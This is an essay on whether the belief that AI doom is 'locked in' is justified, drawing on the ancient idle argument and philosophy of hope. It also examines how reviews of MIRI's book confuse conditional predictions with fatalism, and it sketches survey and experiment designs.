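Comfort and honesty remain reasons to act too, but they can conflict. Telling people they have a few years left would let them decide how to spend the time, but it might also make those years miserable. Doctors face a smaller version of this choice when no treatment will work for a patient.

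In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued for honesty. His imaginary reader asks whether it is unwise to speak plainly when some listeners may do something desperate. He replies that he had tried for a while not to panic people, that it hadn't particularly worked, and that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. Someone who believes doom is locked in can accept that argument, but not his other reason, which was that if people do survive, it will be partly because they talked about the danger.

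### The idle argument

There is a very old argument that effort is pointless whatever the future holds. Cicero, in *De Fato*, a work on fate from 44 BC, presents it with the case of a sick person:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either your recovery or your failure to recover is fated.
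4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the idle argument because, as Cicero explains, anyone who gave in to it would do nothing in life. He adds that the argument can be made without the word "fated", by saying instead that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

A modern version would be that if humanity is going to survive AI, it will survive whether or not anyone campaigns for a halt, and if it isn't, no campaign will save it. This argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, and it would work equally well against wearing a seat belt.

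Cicero also records the answer of Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who believed that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, that fact is complex, because the birth requires Laius to sleep with a woman. Milo likewise cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. A patient may be fated to recover because a doctor treats them, and then calling the doctor is as fated as the recovery.

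*'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) gives the general form of the premise Chrysippus rejected: if an event will occur, it will occur whether or not you do some particular thing. The premise is false whenever your action causes the event. Humanity might survive because people campaigned and governments then imposed a halt, or it might be doomed because everyone who could have campaigned decided there was no point.

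The article on fatalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Chrysippus's reply "seems exactly right", but that it is unclear where a general version of the argument, which doesn't mention fate, goes wrong. The mistake probably lies in the ambiguity of "whether or not". The phrase could mean only that the patient will recover and will either call a doctor or not. This is trivially true if the patient will recover, but it doesn't show what the doctor contributes. The phrase could also mean that the patient would recover even without a doctor. Calling one would then be pointless, but the premise is often false.

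Carneades, a later critic of Chrysippus and the other Stoics, argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power. He thought some things clearly are in our power, and concluded that not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that a version of the idle argument by Alexander, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, is a real difficulty for the Stoics. But if fate does leave people with no real choices, that applies to every choice, from what to eat for breakfast to whether to sign a treaty, so it gives nobody a special reason to give up on preventing AI doom.

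### Where Chrysippus's answer stops

Chrysippus's answer refutes the inference from "doom will happen" to "acting is pointless", but it doesn't refute everyone who thinks that doom is locked in. He accepted that some facts are simple, meaning that they will happen whatever anyone does, and gave the death of Socrates on a fixed day as an example. An asteroid on a collision course that nobody can deflect would be another. Someone who says that such an asteroid will hit whatever we do has compared it with every rocket and bomb that people could send at it, rather than inferring this merely from the fact that it will hit.

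*David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) points out that "human action has no influence on events" is clearly false, since nobody can get divorced without first getting married. This refutes the claim that action never matters, but not the claim that no action will prevent one particular event.

When somebody says that AI will kill everyone whatever anyone does, the listener needs to know how they reached "whatever anyone does". If they started with a high p(doom) and then added those words, they have made the same mistake as the idle argument. If they have considered a halt, a treaty that only some countries join, and decades more alignment research, and found that each would fail, they have a real argument. Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument doesn't address that case, so critics would have to answer it with evidence about chips, governments and AI.

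### What a little doubt does

Even a well-supported argument for lock-in will usually leave some doubt. If it has ten independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%.

Suppose, then, that somebody's q is 0.9. They think a campaign would achieve nothing if doom is locked in, but would cut the risk by one percentage point if it isn't. The overall benefit is:

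reduction in p(doom) = (1 − q) × reduction in the risk if doom is not locked in

That comes to 0.1 × 1, or 0.1 percentage points, which would save 8 million lives on average.

| Probability that doom is locked in (q) | Reduction in p(doom), in percentage points | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 million |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 800,000 |
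| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The campaign's expected benefit falls to zero only if a person is completely certain that nothing can help. Someone who is 99% sure still has a reason to support it, provided that the remaining 1% is a sound estimate and the campaign does no harm.

The campaigners don't necessarily have a sufficient reason to campaign. At a q of 0.9, there is a 90% chance that they will have spent some of their last years on something that could never have worked, when they might have spent them with their children. A person who could contribute very little may reasonably decide that campaigning isn't worth the lost time. But they would be deciding that the benefit is too small, which is different from saying that there is none.

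Doubt also weakens the excuse that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A lifeguard who thinks a swimmer has a one-in-ten chance of still being alive doesn't know whether she can save him, but she can swim out and look. Similarly, if humanity might be able to avert doom, people can still have a duty to try.

### Resignation that causes what it predicts

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagines DeepMind managers ignoring a warning about their new system. Their reasons include doubt, competition, and the thought that if the gloomy prophecies are true, "there's nothing anybody can do about it anyways".

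The managers could shut down their own project, but if their competitors carried on, that might gain the world only a year. If the managers of every leading company reason this way, each continues because they expect the others to, and together they build the AI even though any of them might have been willing to stop.

The same thing can happen to a treaty. In a simple example, a halt will work if at least eight out of ten governments join, and each will join only if it expects at least seven others to. If all ten think the halt is bound to fail, none joins and it fails, even though the same governments, with the same powers, would all join and make it succeed if they expected it to.

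In the case where the halt fails, those who predicted that there would be no halt were right, but those who said that no halt was possible were wrong. Resignation can make a forecast come true without making it true that nobody could have acted at the time. But it can last until nobody can act any more. A patient who refuses treatment because she believes it is too late may keep refusing until it is. In the same way, people who wrongly thought in 2026 that doom was locked in could help make it unavoidable later.

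A belief can be harmful and still be true. News that nobody could deflect an approaching asteroid might cause panic and despair, but the asteroid would still be coming. The harm caused by believing that doom is locked in is a good reason to check the claim carefully before repeating it, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

Anyone who says that resignation will help cause doom is assuming that doom isn't locked in yet, because otherwise resignation would make no difference. A convinced fatalist will reject that assumption, so the accusation won't persuade them. It should be more persuasive to someone who has doubts, because trying to prevent doom that is already locked in would waste some effort, whereas giving up when it isn't could help bring it about.

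### Hope, wishing and despair

On the standard philosophical account, hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible. J. P. Day, whose 1969 definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, required only that the person give the outcome "some degree of probability, however small". Dentsoras (2026) quotes a similar condition from R. S. Downie, who allowed people to hope for what we ordinarily call improbable. Somebody with a p(doom) of 99% can therefore hope that humanity survives. Some philosophers add that a hope is rational only if the outcome is likely enough, so they might call this person's hope unreasonable.

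A high p(doom) doesn't oblige anyone to hope either. Ariel Meirav has pointed out that two people may want the same outcome and agree about its chances, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Andrew Chignell's explanation is that the person who hopes focuses on the outcome being possible, while the person who despairs focuses on how unlikely it is. This fits the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ladish, who argued about how to face very poor odds, not about what the odds were.

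Hope needn't involve self-deception. Philip Pettit has argued that the more substantial kind of hope consists in acting as if the outcome had a good chance. That comes close to the habit of convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky warned against. Adrienne Martin replies that hopeful people don't typically behave as if their chances were better than they are. They accept the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try.

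Someone who is certain that doom is locked in can't hope for survival in any of these senses. They can only wish for it, as a person might wish to be able to fly. Many people with gloomy views on AI say they hope they are wrong. If they mean it, they must think they might be wrong, so their q is below 1 and effort may still be worth something.

People can have hopes about the past or present when they don't know the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hoping that someone who has died did not suffer much. In the same way, a person who doesn't know whether humanity has passed the point of no return can hope that it hasn't.

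Gabriel Marcel, a Christian philosopher, described a hope that isn't directed at any particular outcome. A sick man has this hope if he realises that not everything is necessarily lost even if there is no cure. Such hope may help someone who expects the people and projects he cares about to outlive him. It is harder to see what it could offer if everyone is going to die, unless one shares the faith in God that Marcel thought it depended on.

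### Protesting without hope

A person who believes that doom is locked in can protest against AI development without contradicting themselves. They may want to delay the disaster, to refuse any part in causing it, or to tell those responsible what they have done. A prisoner facing an unjust execution can likewise denounce the judge without expecting a reprieve.

Albert Camus admired something like this attitude. He took Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock uphill forever, as an image of human life, and wrote that we must imagine Sisyphus happy even though his work is hopeless. He also thought people should face death clearly and "die unreconciled" to it. Camus was rejecting religious hope for life after death, and wasn't discussing a disaster that politics might prevent. But his example shows that someone can keep going without expecting to succeed.

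A protester who privately thought that nothing could help would contradict that belief by carrying a sign that said "Stop AI and save humanity", because they would be telling the public that stopping AI could save humanity. They could still protest honestly with a sign that said "You had no right to do this."

Protesting is therefore only weak evidence that a person thinks doom is avoidable. The details of what they ask for are better evidence. MIRI's governance team, for example, worked out in its draft agreement how many chips a person may keep outside a monitored facility, which someone who only wanted to condemn AI companies would have no need to do.

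## How the press and commentators report the two positions

Few people will read MIRI's draft agreement. Most learn what MIRI thinks from a book review, a profile or a radio interview, and a journalist short of space may report MIRI's prediction but leave out its proposal. Someone who learns only of the prediction can easily conclude that MIRI has given up.

### Looking for a count

A search for studies of press coverage of AI found none that measures how often journalists turn a conditional prediction into a claim that doom is locked in. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), research on AI coverage mostly maps its themes or sentiment, and several studies have found that the amount of coverage has risen sharply. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts articles from many countries by the kind of risk they report and calculates how common each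 kind is in each country. Coverage differed significantly between countries for every kind of risk except privacy and security.

Sorting articles by the kind of risk they describe doesn't show whether they present that risk as avoidable. One journalist might write that superintelligence would kill everyone if built, and another that it will kill everyone whatever anybody does. A coder would presumably put both articles in the same category because they describe the same kind of risk.

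*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) is a little more relevant because it examines how individual sentences present danger. It uses FrameNet, a database that groups words by the type of situation they describe. After ChatGPT appeared, the "Warning" frame became much more common in coverage of AI, while "Predicament", which describes somebody in an undesirable situation, became less common. This is at most weak evidence that the press treats AI danger as avoidable. People usually give a warning when there is still time to act, but the frames cover problems of every size, and the researchers could not explain why "Predicament" had declined. They also found that articles now mention "AI risks" or "AI dangers" more often without explaining them, so readers can assume whichever claim they already have in mind.

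A proper count would need a defined sample, such as every article in 50 named outlets that mentioned Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI in the three months after their book came out. For each article, the coders would answer separate questions:

- Does it make clear that the catastrophe depends on somebody building superintelligence?
- Does it report that MIRI wants a halt?
- Does it use "inevitable" or a similar word, and if so, about what?
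- Is the inevitability something MIRI believes, according to the article, or the journalist's own opinion?

The third question matters because "extinction is the inevitable result of building superintelligence" and "superintelligence is inevitable" both use the word "inevitable", but only the second implies that nobody can prevent superintelligence.

Two people should code each article independently, since a phrase like "our fate is sealed" leaves room for judgement. Their raw agreement could be misleading. Suppose each coder finds a claim of lock-in in 10 of 100 articles, but they pick the same article only five times. They agree about 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But two people who each picked 10 articles at random would agree about 82 on average, because they would both say "no" to most of them. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement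 beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Researchers often want at least 0.7 before they trust a count, so these coders would need clearer instructions.

### Eleven reviews of one book

The eleven named reviews compared here show what the confusion between the two positions looks like, but they can't be used to calculate how common it is. They are in English and easy to find, and most date from the last months of 2025.

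Several reviewers carefully report the condition in the book's thesis. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the thesis in full, including its restriction to current techniques and present understanding, and reports the proposed treaty. Kraus complains that the book sometimes assumes society will "sleepwalk into superintelligence", though job losses, scams or terrorism might alarm people along the way. Kraus objects to this as a forecast of how people will act and doesn't mistake it for a claim that they are unable to act differently.

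Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes the same thesis and the authors' remark that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. The news site Transformer's *Book Review* reports the proposed limits on chips and research, and quotes the authors' image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings more money but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows where it is. The authors conclude that we predictably die if we can't stop climbing while we remain unsure, and that prediction applies only if humanity fails to stop.

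In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer is willing to accept that everyone would die if anyone built a general superintelligence, but guesses that the current projects will fall well short of one. A person can therefore agree with the conditional claim in the book's title and still have a fairly low p(doom).

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* also keeps the condition but doesn't mention the call for a halt. It presents the argument in three steps, the first being that humans are "on a path" to superhuman AI. The omission is understandable, since the reviewer is mainly interested in whether such a system could gain enough power to kill everyone. But a reader convinced by the three steps wouldn't learn from the review that the authors think people can leave the path.

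Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* says that if we don't stop our work on machine intelligence, "doom is sealed". In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2025) writes that if companies continue on their current path, an AI will break free and humanity's fate "will be sealed" before anyone notices. Both use the language of fate, but they describe a future point of no return that people would reach only by carrying on.

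Astral Codex Ten describes the proposed ban in detail but gives the probability of doom it attributes to MIRI without any condition. The remaining three reviews, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* and Collier's *More Was Possible*, all contain wording that suggests doom is already locked in.

| Review | What does the catastrophe depend on? | Does it report the call for a halt? | What does it present as settled? |
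|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Building superintelligence with anything like current techniques | Yes | Superintelligence "will predictably be developed" |
| Ethics Unwrapped | The same | Yes | Catastrophe, if superintelligence comes before alignment |
| *Book Review* (Transformer) | Continuing to build more powerful AI | Yes | Nothing |
| The Argument | Companies succeeding in their plans | Yes | Nothing, though some AI builders think superintelligence is inevitable |
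| Understanding AI | Anyone inventing superintelligence | No | Nothing |
| Mind Matters | Not stopping | By implication | Doom, if we don't stop |
| Albergotti | Companies staying on their current path | In part (companies should shut down) | Humanity's fate, once an AI escapes |
| Astral Codex Ten | No condition given with its probability | Yes | Nothing on MIRI's behalf |
| Collier | Building superintelligence | Yes | "We're obviously doomed" |
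| Truthdig | Building superintelligence in the near future | Yes | Our fate, as of 2022 |
| Reason | No condition beyond the book's title | Yes | Both the building and the killing |

All the reviewers who use the language of fate, except Understanding AI, also mention somewhere in the same article that the authors want a halt. Only Reason plainly describes the authors as calling the creation of superintelligence inevitable. Even if these eleven articles were a random sample, one case in eleven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to nearly 40%.

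### Four accounts that suggest lock-in

The reviewer for Reason, a libertarian magazine, writes that the authors believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these machines will inevitably kill everyone. Taken literally, those are the two premises of the argument that doom is locked in. A few paragraphs later, the reviewer reports that the authors want all AI research to stop immediately, and calls the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The authors would have no reason to propose a ban if they thought nothing could prevent superintelligence.

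The reviewer may only have meant that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence if it continues. This would fit the demand to stop, and it is close to the book's line, quoted by Kraus, that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", though a predictable event need not be inevitable. At the end of the review, the reviewer criticizes the authors for offering "stasis and despair". A critic can fairly call a halt that might last decades "stasis", but "despair" doesn't fit people who think the halt could work.

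Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk is harder to classify, because she knows the field well and worries about superintelligence herself. She describes MIRI as believing that other safety researchers won't admit "we're obviously doomed". Later she writes that, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities, it is hard to believe the book's arguments for "the absolute certainty of AI doom" or its arguments that attempts to prevent doom must fail. Together, those two claims are almost exactly the definition of lock-in.

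Yet early in the review Collier gives MIRI's view as "Our only hope is not to try", meaning not to try building superintelligence. The attempts MIRI expects to fail are other people's efforts to make superintelligence safe. A specialist will understand this from the context, but anyone who saw only the later sentence would misunderstand it. Collier also reports that mainstream safety organisations think MIRI's policies "can't be implemented". They doubt that a halt is possible, while MIRI believes it is.

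The Atlantic published Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* in August 2025, shortly before the book came out. Wong writes that the doomers are moving closer to "a sort of fatalism". His evidence is Soares's remark that "we've run out of time" to put sufficient technological safeguards in place. Wong adds that the doomers can now only raise the alarm.

"Fatalism" is a reasonable word for Soares's view of the safeguards, since he thinks no effort will produce them in time. But people raise an alarm so that somebody will respond. Soares also told Wong that it is silly to talk about seat belts while driving toward a cliff. The seat belts are the companies' safety measures, and the obvious alternative is to brake. Wong may have written "a sort of" because he felt that "fatalism" didn't quite fit. It would have been accurate to say that the doomers were becoming fatalistic about technical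 fixes.

NPR, the American public radio network, described the same change of direction more clearly. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (the version published by the radio station WBHM), the reporter Martin Kaste explains in one sentence that Soares and a MIRI colleague have given up on alignment and have instead written a book begging humanity "to slam on the brakes".

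The Truthdig review recalls that in 2022 Yudkowsky "half-jokingly argued" that we should accept our fate and think about how best to die with dignity. The title of his post and its line that survival was "unattainable" invite this reading, but further down he rejected the idea of giving up.

Truthdig's review describes the book more accurately. The reviewer points out that the title leaves out a condition, and that the authors mean everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future. The reviewer also quotes their assurance that "We're not here to tell you that you're doomed" and gives their reason, which is that humanity could still decide not to build it. The reviewer complains that the omission hides their wish to build superintelligence eventually, once they know how to do so safely.

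The Truthdig reviewer's view is closer to lock-in than MIRI's is. The review argues that nobody could keep a self-improving system under control, so annihilation would follow if anyone built superintelligence "at any point", even after centuries of research. This is the strongest form of the first premise in the argument for lock-in. The reviewer rejects the second premise and calls for a permanent ban, but admits that with so much money in the race, it is easier to imagine the world ending than the race ending.

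### Pessimism from the reviewers

Several other reviewers also doubt that anyone will stop AI. The writers at Ethics Unwrapped say they are less optimistic than the authors appear to be in their last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope". The Argument's reviewer would like nobody to build superintelligence but doesn't expect the world to give up the wealth that AI researchers promise, at least without proof of the danger. Albergotti writes that there "may not really be a choice", because humanity has never stopped innovating, even despite grave risks. He also thinks extinction is very unlikely, so he rejects the first premise but comes close to accepting the second.

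Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that he and most people in AI safety think AI "is coming whether we like it or not". He gives this as one reason they prefer gradual measures to MIRI's ban. On his account, MIRI's more moderate colleagues are the ones who treat the technology as unstoppable. Later in the review, he doubts whether governments will try arms control for AI, but says he never really doubted that major countries could run a decent system if they all agreed to. He wishes the book had spent more time on how to get them to agree.

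Counting Truthdig's reviewer, five of the eleven are themselves pessimistic about stopping AI, which may also lead readers to confuse the two claims. A hurried reader of Albergotti's article learns that two researchers expect AI to kill everyone, and then that there may be no choice. The first opinion is the researchers' and the second is the reviewer's, but they are easy to remember as a single message.

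### Where the confusion comes from

The word "doom" causes some of the confusion because it can mean either ruin or fate. Kraus notes that the New York Times has called Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom", and people expect a prophet to foretell what must happen. The Argument's reviewer says one of the book's premises is that all existing plans to prevent extinction are "clearly doomed". Here "doomed" describes the plans that companies and researchers were pursuing, which did not include a halt. A reader could easily shorten this to "we are clearly doomed", which is a different claim.

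Smaller words can also remove the condition. "If" leaves open whether something will happen, while "when" and "once" usually suggest that it will. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, summarises Yudkowsky as saying that once superintelligent systems exist, "we're all doomed". The sentence is conditional, but it sounds as though the systems will be built. The NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025) opens with the question of what happens "when we make" an AI smarter than us. Its photo caption corrects the impression by reporting Soares's view that time is running out to stop such an AI, which implies that it can still be stopped. A podcast introduction from March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, avoids the problem with "if we keep going down the path we're on".

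The label "doomer" is just as unreliable in the press. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes AI doomers as a small community of researchers, scientists and policy experts who believe that AI could become so capable that it would be very bad for humanity. This description doesn't specify how likely they think this is or whether anyone could prevent it. Mind Matters describes most doomers as wanting to continue towards superintelligence while aware of the risks. By that usage, Yudkowsky and Soares are exceptions because they want to stop. Wong reports in the Atlantic that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer cult" that included people who wanted regulation and feared job losses.

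Journalists are especially likely to drop the conditions attached to a probability. Alexander writes that MIRI is cagey about how likely it thinks AI is to wipe out humanity, but that its figure seems to be about 95–99%. That range is his own estimate, and he doesn't say whether it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. A journalist who wrote "MIRI puts the risk at 95–99%" would present an outsider's guess as an official figure, without making clear what it was a probability of.

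Semafor corrected a different mistake about numbers. An earlier version of Albergotti's article reported that 5% of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to human extinction. In the survey, the median researcher had given extinction a 5% chance. The first version described a small minority who were sure of doom, when a typical researcher thought it unlikely but possible. The mistake could have left readers thinking that people who worry about extinction are certain it will happen.

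Shortened quotations cause similar misunderstandings, and so does the book's own title. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits that the claim is limited to superintelligence built with current techniques and present understanding, and Truthdig is right that most readers will take the title literally. Someone who knows only the title may wrongly think that superintelligence can never be safe. But the title keeps the "if", so it gives them no reason to think that somebody is bound to build it. The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, is conditional too. A critic who expects governments to do nothing could change "would" to "will", but this would add a prediction about governments without proving that they are powerless.

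Penguin, the British publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took some care to prevent readers from thinking the book says doom is already locked in. The description on its website warns that the race to build superhuman AI has put us on the path to extinction, but adds that "it's not too late to change course". People who have read only a headline about the book won't have seen this.

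MIRI's own forecasts also make it easy to drop the condition. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI writes that its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe "if smarter-than-human AI is developed this decade", and that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. A reader who combines these statements will reasonably conclude that MIRI expects a catastrophe. To see that MIRI also thinks people can avoid it, the reader has to understand that the timing forecast assumes that nobody intervenes.

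The authors have also talked as though their own deaths, or their listeners', were nearly certain. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Unlike the book's thesis, this figure is unconditional, so the remaining half a percent has to cover a successful treaty, a solution to alignment and every other way Roose could die. Most adults have more than a half-percent chance of dying from something else within several years, so Yudkowsky probably hadn't worked the number out carefully. Still, a journalist who heard it could understandably think that Yudkowsky saw no way out, because giving a treaty so small a chance is close to calling the chance negligible.

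Stories about pensions give the same impression. Truthdig reports that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement contributions, and asks what the point would be if superintelligence is about to kill everyone. But this policy, like Soares's decision not to save, isn't evidence that MIRI thinks nothing can help.

Interviews can have this effect even without a misquotation. In the NPR story, Kaste asked Soares whether everything around them would really go away in a few years. Soares replied that it might take a couple of years or a dozen, then said that all of it was "what's at stake". He was answering a question about timing and didn't repeat that people could prevent the loss. "At stake" implies that humanity might still avoid it, but listeners are more likely to remember the number of years.

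Critics can fairly complain that MIRI's earlier wording sounded fatalistic. It described survival as unattainable, offered a strategy of dying with dignity and quoted a 99.5% chance of death. The complaint is much weaker against the book, which denies that its readers are doomed. A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and asked for "all hands on deck". Journalists writing about their present position should quote their present statements, or at least date the old ones.

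### Do frightening messages make people give up?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to frighten the public. According to Alexander, the moderates think a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with governments, universities and companies, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. Each side believes the message it considers honest is also the more persuasive. Yudkowsky told Semafor that the book might put some people off, but somebody had to say what was happening and "see how the world responds".

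Some critics fear that people who hear that everyone will probably die may decide there is no point in doing anything. Reason's reviewer worries instead that frightened people will hand too much power to governments and large companies, or even turn to terrorism. The reviewer offers no data for this, though history has examples of both panic and resignation. The two reactions can occur together, since the same article might make one reader give up and another volunteer.

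*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a March 2026 survey at Harvard University in which 89 people completed the same questionnaire before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

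Support for action did not fall as these people's estimates rose, which is weak evidence that hearing about the danger didn't make many of them give up. Almost everybody supported action beforehand, so there was little room for an increase, and the change from 93% to 96% amounts to two or three people. Someone can also agree that a problem should be a global priority while thinking that nobody will solve it. And people completed the questionnaire at the event, so their answers can't show whether any of them gave up later.

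The question assumed unimpeded development, so a person could leave the event more afraid of what such development would bring and also more hopeful that governments would halt it. The higher median therefore doesn't show that the audience became more pessimistic about humanity's chances overall, let alone that anyone came to think doom was locked in.

Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. This would be expected if the information was new to the first group and familiar to the second, though newcomers may also be more easily swayed by a confident speaker. Because the audience chose to attend, it probably didn't include people who avoid frightening news, who might be the most likely to give up. Field's 2025 reading exercise used a comparison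 text, which makes it a better test of persuasion, but it measured agreement with statements about AI rather than willingness to act.

Researchers would have to randomly assign readers to different versions of an article to find out whether its wording makes people give up. One version could report only that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built. Another could add that the experts who warn of this think governments can prevent it. A third could claim that it is too late to prevent, and a fourth could be about something else. Readers would then estimate the danger, say whether governments could still prevent it, and get a chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell readers of the third version that its claim was invented for the experiment.

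Comparing the first two versions would be the most useful for journalists. If readers of the first were less likely to think that governments could act, or less likely to write a letter, leaving out the proposed halt would do measurable harm even though every sentence in the article was accurate.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the Harvard survey. Suppose 10% of readers wrote a letter after one version and 13% after another. Researchers would need about 1,800 readers for each version, or roughly 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.
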